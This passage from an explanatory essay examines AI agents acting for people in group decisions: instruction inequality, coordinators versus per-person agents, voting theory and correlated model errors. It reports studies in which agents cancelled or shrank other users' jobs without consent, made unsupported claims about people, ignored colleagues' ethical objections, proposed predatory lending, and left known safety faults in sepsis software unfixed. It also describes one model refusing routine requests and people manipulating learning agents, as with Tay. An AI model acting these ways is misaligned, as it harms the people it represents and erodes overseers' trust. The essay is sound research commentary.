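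The results were nevertheless very unequal, whereas humans bargaining with each other most often split evenly. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of Imas's talk on *Agentic Interactions*, 73% of the variation depended on who wrote the instructions. Measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience accounted for 17%, and differences in the instructions for 63%. These figures overlap because a person's traits affect what they write.

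When agents bargained, results varied at least as much as they did among humans, even though agents don't get nervous or tired and often run on the same model. The principals' gender also predicted the results, although the agents had no information about it, and the gap was the reverse of the one between human negotiators. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality.

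Project Deal found almost the reverse about instructions. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others told them to be nice, but this made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the prices people had asked for. The choice of model mattered more, whereas changing the model made little difference in the used-car experiment.

Differences between the set-ups may explain much of this. A used-car agent followed a detailed strategy that its principal could test and improve, while a Project Deal agent had a few remarks from an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic also compared its most capable model with its smallest, and its sample of 69 volunteers from one company was too small to rule out a modest effect of instructions. It seems likely that the model and the instructions both matter, and that instructions matter most when people have the time and skill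 to refine them.

In public decisions, that would favour people who prepare well. A lobbying group could run hundreds of practice discussions to find the instructions that move a budget furthest, while most residents would just answer the interview. In the budget study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

### Giving agents a more equal say

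Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets. Each agent could speak up to ten times, for example, but whenever it chose instead of in a fixed order. Nobody has tested this, and agents might all save their turns for the end, when speaking seems to count most. A limit on turns also wouldn't stop an agent from writing long messages. A word limit and a new random order in each round would deal more directly with two of the advantages in the experiment.

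Uncooperative behaviour is harder to limit. If stubborn agents get more of what they want, every principal has a reason to ask for one. But the budget always adds up to 100%, so the principals can't all gain this way, and the discussion would lose the compromises that make it worth having.

Organisers could instead write the instructions themselves and let people supply only their views. The study with real people worked much like this. The researchers limited most of the agents' messages to 15 words, told the agents not to deceive or manipulate anyone, and assigned their level of cooperation at random. But a principal who cares deeply about a subject may have a good reason to want a more forceful agent.

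Another option is to have a formula make the final decision instead of the Policy Writer. The agents could discuss the budget and then submit numbers for the formula to combine, so long messages would help only if they persuaded other agents. Formulas have weaknesses too. Suppose four people want 20% of the budget to go to a priority and a fifth wants 40%. The average is 24%, but the fifth person can raise it to 36% by asking for 100%. The median, or middle value, stays at 20% either way, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the fifth person feels, and the medians for four priorities may not add up to 100%.

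If everyone used the same model, nobody would have the advantage of a better one. This matters most when models differ a lot in ability. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. But people would still differ in how well they instruct the model. In the Gemini experiment, message length and cooperation each made more difference than the choice of model.

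*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two related proposals: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work in a market, where a buyer can choose among sellers, but it makes little sense for a town budget, because everyone the budget affects has to be part of the same decision.

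### Whether human discussions are any fairer

According to the same paper, it is still an open question whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequality that already exists. Human groups are a low standard for comparison because high-status speakers and organised interests tend to dominate them. Equal turns and aliases remove some of that advantage.

No study has measured both kinds of inequality on the same scale. The used-car experiment comes closest. Its results suggest that agents can be at least as unequal as people, although a private sale is very different from a public discussion.

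Inequality between agents is harder to see than inequality between people in a meeting, where everyone notices the man who won't stop talking and a good facilitator can interrupt him. Participants in Project Deal didn't notice that a weaker model had cost them money. Similarly, a resident reading her agent's polite, sensible messages would have no reason to suspect that another style would have served her better.

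On the other hand, inequality between agents is much easier to study and correct. An organiser can rerun a discussion with the speaking order reversed or the models swapped, and see whether the budget changes. A town meeting can't be tested this way, because nobody can change everyone's gender and social status and run it again. Agents could well be fairer than an ordinary meeting if organisers do these tests and publish the results. Otherwise, people who are good at writing instructions may gain the advantage that good speakers have in a meeting.

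### Whether represented people change their minds

A process could represent everyone equally and still lose one of the main benefits of deliberation, which is its effect on the people who take part. *Let the Public Govern AI*, a Tech Policy Press article whose author has organised hundreds of deliberative polls, says that participants become better informed and better at weighing trade-offs. Demos' account of the Camden trial describes people who make friends, grasp unfamiliar problems and change their minds about things they never expected to, and attributes this to the relationships they form.

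Anthis and colleagues asked participants for their own preferred budget before and after each process. People who took part directly changed theirs by 15.4 percentage points on average, and people who had an agent changed theirs by 13.9, about 90% as much. The difference is statistically significant but small.

That seems to weaken the objection considerably, but the figure needs careful interpretation. Everyone in the study had just answered questions about an unfamiliar topic and then followed a discussion of it. Some would probably have given a different budget the second time anyway, since people often change their answers when ordinary surveys repeat a question, and the study had no comparison group that simply waited and answered again.

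Participants may also have changed their minds without learning anything. A participant might have read a good argument, or she might have drifted towards the last budget on the screen, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two. In either case, text from language models changed her mind, whereas a deliberative poll gives participants balanced information and access to experts and other citizens.

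The result also applies only to people who were watching. An agent that joins a discussion without telling its principal can't change her views. It might concede an argument she has never heard, and she would then see only that the group had decided against her. Anthis and colleagues accept that this is a risk of representation, since the person isn't there to reconsider.

How much is lost depends on why deliberation is valuable. If its purpose is to base decisions on informed opinions, an agent could in principle work out what its principal would think after hearing the arguments, although models have so far been bad at predicting this. If its purpose is to help citizens understand one another and accept decisions they dislike, they have to do it themselves. But as with voting proxies, only people who would otherwise have taken part lose anything.

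An agent could also bring back some of the discussion. It could show its principal the strongest argument against her view, explain how it had responded, and ask whshe still held that view. This would give her a reason to reconsider and a chance to correct the agent. It would take only a few minutes, but Habermolt's users rarely spent even that long.

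## One agent for each person or one agent for everyone

Most AI representatives serve one person each. A group could instead share a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests and acts for all of them. The choice matters most when people compete for something limited, because agents that each do their best for one person can leave the group worse off.

Suppose four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models. Each researcher has one job that needs 50 tokens. The jobs are worth 10, 8, 3 and 1 if they finish, and nothing if they don't.

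| How the group spends its 100 tokens | Jobs finished | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent spends 25 on its own job | None | 0 |
| The two least valuable jobs start first | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| The group picks two jobs at random | Any two | 11 on average |
| A coordinator picks the best two | 10 and 8 | 18 |

An equal split wastes the whole budget, even though it looks fair. The coordinator gets the most from the budget but leaves two researchers with nothing, so it needs a rule for weighing people's interests that can justify this. Separate agents, each loyal to a different one of the four people, need a procedure for reaching a sensible joint plan.

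### How a coordinator could weigh people's interests

In an assistance game, a model used in AI alignment research, a robot helps a person without knowing at first what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that serves several people. When their preferences differ, the robot has to combine them. It could maximise the sum of everyone's benefits, or the benefit to whoever is worst off. In the example, maximising the sum favours the jobs worth 10 and 8. The worst-off rule ranks every plan equally, even the one that finishes no jobs, because somebody gets nothing under each plan.

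Adding up benefits requires numbers that mean the same thing for everyone. An agent may know only how each person ranks the options, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rules for combining rankings have a serious limit. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

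- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It ranks all the options consistently, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow showed that with three or more options, the only rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide the group's ranking whatever anyone else wants.

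Reasonable rules can therefore disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs chooses B, and so would the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses.

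The example also shows why the last condition is hard to meet. A beats B by one vote in a straight choice between them, but the Borda count puts B ahead because of where voters placed C. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual way to avoid dictatorship is to relax this condition.

Arrow's theorem isn't an argument for giving everyone their own agent, because if 23 agents submit these rankings, somebody still has to choose a rule for combining them. But the agents' rankings can be published for anyone to recount, while a coordinator may combine people's wishes in a way that nobody can see.

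AI companies already do something similar when they train one model on many people's judgements. In a common method, people choose between pairs of answers, and a scoring model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the Habermas Machine also uses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by the model's scores gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

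The Borda count tends to rank answers that many people find acceptable above ones that some love and others hate. Critics say this favours bland answers. Using the Borda count is a choice about how to treat disagreement, and a company can make that choice without realising that it has chosen a voting rule.

### Why people might mislead a coordinator

A coordinator also depends on what people tell it. If the researcher whose job is worth 3 says it is worth 9, the coordinator finishes her job and the one worth 10. The real total falls from 18 to 13, but she is better off. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure with three or more possible outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want.

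Such lies may be easy to plan. In a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied robots that learn from people's behaviour. They found a fast way to calculate which behaviour would best mislead robots that use one common type of learning. They compare this to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. In 2016, pranksters taught it to make racist comments within 24 hours by feeding it extreme material.

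Their solution is to have people show what they want by doing work that benefits them directly, so that a misleading choice means giving up some of that benefit. In a simple vote with three people and three options, people with a third of the possible preferences could gain by misrepresenting them when the signal had no direct consequences. This fell to a ninth when people got as much from their own choice as from the robot's. The four researchers, for example, could first spend a small personal allowance on their own jobs, and the coordinator could learn from their choices. But this doesn't suit many public decisions, such as whether to build a flood wall, because people can't each build a small one to show how much they want it.

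Separate agents don't remove the temptation to exaggerate, since people can tell their agents to do it for them.

### How loyal agents can fail their principals

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study settings where each person has their own agent. They separate problems of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents don't work well together. Agents can fail to cooperate even when each one does exactly what its principal wants.

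A simplified version of their example has two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a slower coastal road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car's passenger if only that car uses it, and 3 if both do. The coastal road is worth 2. The motorway is therefore better for each car's own passenger, whatever the other car does. Both cars take it, for a total of 6. If one had taken the coastal road, the total would have been 8.

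Neither car has misunderstood its passenger or made a mistake. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the loss can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is perfectly loyal and capable, so better alignment between each agent and its principal would not help.

A procedure for taking turns on the motorway could raise each passenger's average from 3 to 4, because each would get 6 on one trip and 2 on the next. The cars would need some way to agree on the turns and rely on each other to keep to them.

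### Coordinators and teams with a shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared coordinators with teams in which each agent served one user, across 77 scenarios. The researchers tested up to five models in each of four environments: a computing budget, a queue for software fixes, a clinic, and group orders and bookings. Only some teams could exchange messages. The researchers chose requests that current models can easily handle one at a time, so that differences would come from coordination.

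The computing budget was a larger version of the four-job example. Between 4 and 16 users had jobs to run overnight, and there were never enough tokens for all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Users told their agents about deadlines and consequences, but gave no numerical values. The researchers had assigned a value to each job, and they scored each group by the total value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the best possible total.

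| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages helped a lot, but these teams still achieved less than half as much as the coordinators.

Large teams suffered from inaction. In teams of four that could exchange messages, about two-thirds of Sonnet 5's agents did something, compared with only a tenth in teams of 16. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents were more active, but the share that acted also fell, from 82% to a quarter. Late starts and, especially, spending on jobs that never finished were also associated with lower scores.

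Other agents did too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 never did. Sessions with this interference usually produced more value than sessions of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the agents were cancelling less important work. This interference may be good for the group, but a user whose job disappears overnight has reason to feel that nobody was protecting her interests.

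### Missed appointments and unread messages

In the clinic, the calendar was full, and patients with urgent problems called during the morning. To succeed, an agent had to book the urgent patient in time, which meant moving a routine patient to a new appointment. Teams had 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. In half of the scenarios, all the facts about a patient's urgency came in one call, and in the rest they were spread over two to five calls, some from relatives or other people.

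| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Several calls: team | Several calls: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

Teams of agents did worse than a single agent in every comparison. The gap was small for three of the models when one caller supplied all the facts, but GPT-5.6 Sol's team did much worse than its single agent when the facts were spread across callers.

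Missing information explains only part of this. When the facts were spread over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end of the session for 80% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed. The agents often booked these patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messaging between agents didn't reliably help. Opus 5's teams succeeded more often without it (81.0% against 69.5%), probably because all the agents could read and write shared patient notes.

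In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Nearly every team sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents were checking out while messages were still waiting.

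Agents also made changes that went against the request in 65% to 77% of team sessions, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude teams' sessions, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues don't show that these unsupported claims caused the bad results, and they used a Claude model to identify the claims without checking its judgements against people's. Still, making such claims is a serious fault in a representative, because the other agents may act on them and can't ask the person concerned.

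### When every agent leaves a problem to the others

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each person feels less responsible. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. It also seems to affect AI agents, even when they share a goal.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 business tasks. The researchers' summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, describes a bank that wanted higher profits from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas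 and offering them loans that refinance automatically. On consulting tasks like this one, some agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Opus 4.5.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happens. In one task, agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the software.

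The team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7. The researchers then checked whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to another agent.

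In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, so an organisation can't assume that a team that works safely on one job will work safely on another. All the models came from Anthropic.

These teams shared one goal, so conflicts between users can't explain their failures. The same problem could be worse with AI representatives, because one that ignores the group's budget may be doing exactly what its principal asked, while a programmer who ignores a dangerous fault is at least neglecting the team's own goal.

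### Leads, priorities and procedures

Reviews and group chats didn't reliably solve the software teams' problems. The most dependable fix was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the project manager write down what the system had to achieve. Reviewers, by contrast, could ask for changes but weren't responsible for the final result.

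A similar approach worked for the shared computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues kept a separate agent for each user and added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved Claude teams of every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

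Simply appointing a lead can backfire. In the software queue, four users each wanted a fix approved before a release, but shared testing machines couldn't check all four in time. These are Opus 5's results in the hardest of the three scenarios:

| Arrangement | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% |
| Team | 65% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% |
| Team with a lead and the release manager's priorities | 95% |
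| Team with the manager's priorities but no lead | 97% |

The versions with priorities ran only a few times, but the difference is large. The agents mainly lacked a clear order of importance. One prompt the researchers tried for the lead included the warning that "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody", which is what went wrong in the four-job example.

The researchers improved the clinic's procedures by telling every agent in the teams to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the scenarios, overtaking the coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, against 74.2% for the coordinator. The comparison favours the teams because the coordinator didn't receive the new instructions, but the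 teams' improvement still shows that much of the original gap came from fixable habits and not from having separate agents.

For group orders, a lead made no difference, but a simple software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. When the researchers reran sessions in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the request, the reruns succeeded 45.5% of the time without changes and 73.1% with the rule.

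These remedies suit problems where somebody already knows what matters most. The clinic had a policy on urgent patients, and the release manager had ranked the fixes. In a public budget, people disagree about the ranking, so the agents would need an accepted way to agree on one before a lead could apply it. No users in the experiments lied about how important their jobs were, so the experiments couldn't test how well a coordinator would handle the strategic behaviour that Gibbard's theorem predicts.

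### When separate agents make bargaining better

Separate agents don't always harm the group. In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment, 243 people bargained in groups of three. Each player started with coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and a trade went ahead only if another player accepted it.

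Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

When participants were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. But only the delegate seemed to improve results. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the advisor and 2.6 for the coach. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The average individual gain of 2.8 points wasn't significant either.

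The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". Accepted trades proposed by the AI created more joint value than those proposed by people, though the difference was clear only in the advisor games. Players with an advisor changed 29% of its proposed trades, more often making them smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own offers after hearing from the coach. The players may have had good reasons for not following the AI, since modest, even trades can build trust, which matters less in a short game with strangers than among neighbours who will bargain again. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond.

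The delegates did not seem to exploit people who bargained for themselves. In games where delegates were available, players who never used one to make an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did, and about a fifth more than players in the earlier study without AI. Delegates may have helped everyone by proposing better trades. But people chose whether to use the AI, so better bargainers may have preferred to play by themselves. Players who ignored the advisor didn't gain in the same way, even though about as many AI-proposed trades went through in those games.

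Loyal agents are likely to serve a group better when the rules require them to get one another's consent. In the chip game, an agent could gain only by offering something that another player would accept. With the shared computing budget, an agent didn't have to ask anyone before spending tokens that everyone needed. However, a rule that requires everyone's consent would let a single agent block a decision.

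*Choose Your Agent* suggests giving people a short time to veto a delegate's move before it takes effect. This could keep most of the benefit and restore some control, as long as people don't feel obliged to check every move.

### What a coordinator costs

A coordinator creates a single point of failure. If it mistakes the job worth 8 for one worth 2, it will finish the jobs worth 10 and 3 instead of those worth 10 and 8, and the group will lose 5. It also reads everyone's requests and controls the whole budget, so one misleading message could do more damage than if it reached an agent that controls a single job. Separate agents offer only partial protection, because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

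People who lose also have no advocate. The owner of the job worth 8 would see that it hadn't run, but she might never learn that the coordinator had misjudged it. Her own agent could have pointed out the error before the money was spent. Having an advocate matters more when the loss is serious. A researcher can resubmit her job the next night, but someone whose care the council has cut needs to know why and be able to appeal.

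Conitzer and colleagues consider letting groups that disagree have separate AI systems. This may respect minorities better than imposing one compromise on everyone. But some decisions, such as whether a town builds a flood wall, have to apply to everyone, and systems with different goals may conflict. They suggest avoiding AI systems with competing goals where possible, or designing them to make conflict less likely.

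Combining a team lead with personal agents is a promising compromise. The lead can stop the group from wasting its budget, and each person still has an agent to argue for her. In one of their instructions to the leads, Paliskara and colleagues also ruled out giving anyone a larger share for prompt or cooperative behaviour. This rule could limit the influence that people gain by giving their agents better instructions.

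The lead would still have a lot of power, so people would need to agree on its priorities and be able to challenge how it applied them. Letting agents object may do little harm to the group's results. In some versions of the shared-budget experiment, the researchers told users' agents to follow the lead's decisions and raise only new facts. Adding this instruction and one about releasing unspent tokens changed the average score by less than one percentage point.

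## When many representatives run on the same model

Giving everyone a separate agent protects a group from a coordinator's mistakes only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes. The jury theorem, the best-known argument for trusting majorities, depends on the same condition. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Errors are independent when one voter's mistake gives no hint about whether another voter is also mistaken.

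### How 101 voters can be worth fewer than five

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a river will flood, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 61 people are right, give or take five, so the number rarely falls below the 51 needed.

If these people are replaced by 101 AI proxies that are each right 80% of the time but always answer alike, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Each proxy is more accurate than the person it replaced, but the group is less accurate because the other 100 proxies only repeat the first one's answer.

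Real voters fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two voters' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. A group of n voters then has an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 101 voters and a correlation of r = 0.2, the effective number is 101/21, or about 4.8. The denominator grows because each voter shares some error with each of the 100 others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the underlying result to work by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. As the group grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

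| Correlation between errors | What 101 voters are worth | What any number of voters is worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, not how often the majority is right. Suppose the members of one group are each right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% on the rest. The members of another are each right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 35% on the rest. Both groups have an average accuracy of 75% and an error correlation of about 0.21. But if the groups are large enough, the first group's majority is almost always right, while the second's gets about a fifth of the questions wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that shared influences limit a large majority's accuracy only if they sometimes make the typical voter more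 likely to be wrong than right.

### Choices with no correct answer

The jury theorem covers only questions that have a correct answer. Whether the river will flood has one, but whether a town should build a library or a playground may not. If 60 residents want the library and 41 want the playground, the 41 haven't made a mistake, and their proxies haven't made a correlated error by voting alike.

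Proxies can still misjudge what their principals want, and they can share such errors on any question. In the earlier vote of 52,000 to 48,000, proxies with independent errors cast about 51,600 votes in favour, give or take 95. If the proxies' votes strayed in the same direction with a correlation of only 0.01, the count would typically swing by about 3,000 votes, nearly twice the 1,600 that separate the expected count from a tie. Someone comparing a handful of proxies would probably not notice such a small correlation.

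### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model share errors, but so do models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would produce some agreement among people too. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had built them.

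*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

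Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

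Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, though a cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models can be a useful check on their reasoning, except when they all share a misconception. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

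None of these studies measured whether proxies from different suppliers would misrepresent the same people. For a vote on preferences, that matters more than whether they get the same exam questions wrong.

### The same warning on two roads

Identical agents can also produce a bad group outcome by reacting in the same way to the same news. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds, each representing a day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road. If the drivers split evenly, everyone's journey took 60 minutes, and if they all used the same road, it took 100.

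All the agents received the same daily bulletin, which differed between versions of the experiment.

| Bulletin | What the agents did | Typical average journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all switched roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | Swung back and forth less widely | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | Stayed fairly close to an even split | 64 minutes |
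| The tip, with a warning that many drivers might follow it | About 96% used the same road | 95 minutes |

The warning prevented what it predicted, because most agents stayed on the crowded road. In explaining their choice, they often mentioned other drivers switching. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road spent 95 minutes travelling and could have cut this to 26 if it alone had switched. Few agents ever switched, and all ten groups were still stuck in this pattern after 100 rounds.

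Each agent had a slightly different instruction about how much it minded delays and a record of its own last five journeys, but these differences were too small to outweigh a message that every agent received. An AI representative usually has much more information about its principal, but a model can still fall back on its usual response, as Habermolt's similar opinions suggested.

The researchers gave the same tip and warning to six groups of 20 people, whose journeys averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which probably helped keep the roads balanced. Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, in 24 groups.

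| Group of 20 | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 62 | – | 62 |
| 15 people and 5 agents | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 people and 10 agents | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 5 people and 15 agents | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 agents | – | 96 | 96 |

Where agents made up at least half of the group, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, this made the average travel time much shorter than in all-agent groups, though still longer than in all-human groups. The agents bore all of the delay, travelling for 80 minutes while the people travelled for 44. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people who delegate to agents could lose out in this way, but the agents in the game had no clients, so this remains a hypothesis.

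The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also lengthened journeys for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by only three to five minutes. When the researchers turned on GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, its agents no longer got stuck on one road. But agents running on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, got stuck even without the warning. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing.

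### An idle server and a private random number

In a later study, the agents had accurate information and no warning, and they still crowded together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to run it before a deadline. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as out of service, but the agents also had a record that A had just completed a job. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have finished eight of the nine.

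Four of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent all or nearly all jobs to A, so six jobs finished and B stood idle. When the other eight agents all chose A, the ninth had a two-thirds chance of success there but would have been guaranteed a place on B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server, B, and did even worse, finishing 4.9 jobs on average.

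The agents couldn't see one another's choices, so they weren't copying one another. Because they shared the same model and information, they had the same probability of choosing A, and for most models that probability was close to 100%. Even with the best possible shared probability, 74%, the agents would finish only 7.4 jobs on average, because chance would sometimes send too many jobs to one server. Telling agents on two of the models that nine of them were waiting didn't reliably spread them out.

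Giving each agent a private random number between 0 and 1, with no instructions for using it, did help. The average number of jobs finished rose from 6.0 to 7.4 with Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini. In one test, Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, and chose it two-thirds of the time when it was higher. The numbers had to differ within the group. Sol's agents finished an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine received the same number, compared with 7.3 when the researchers distributed the same set of numbers so that no two agents in a group shared one. The share of requests going to A was almost the same in both cases.

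The remedy didn't work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept choosing A almost every time, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Crowding isn't always harmful, since all the jobs fitted on A when only six were left.

### Drifting towards the model's own views

A representative may drift from its principal's view during a debate. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents to debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, the agents rated how serious the problem was. Another agent, instructed only "You are an American", revealed the model's default view. The partisan agents moved towards that default, even when the "American" agent wasn't in the debate and even when two Republicans were talking to each other.

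The researchers then retrained one of the models to have a different political leaning, which took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. Agents with unchanged biographies moved towards the new default. A supplier could therefore shift the positions of thousands of representatives without altering anything their principals had told them.

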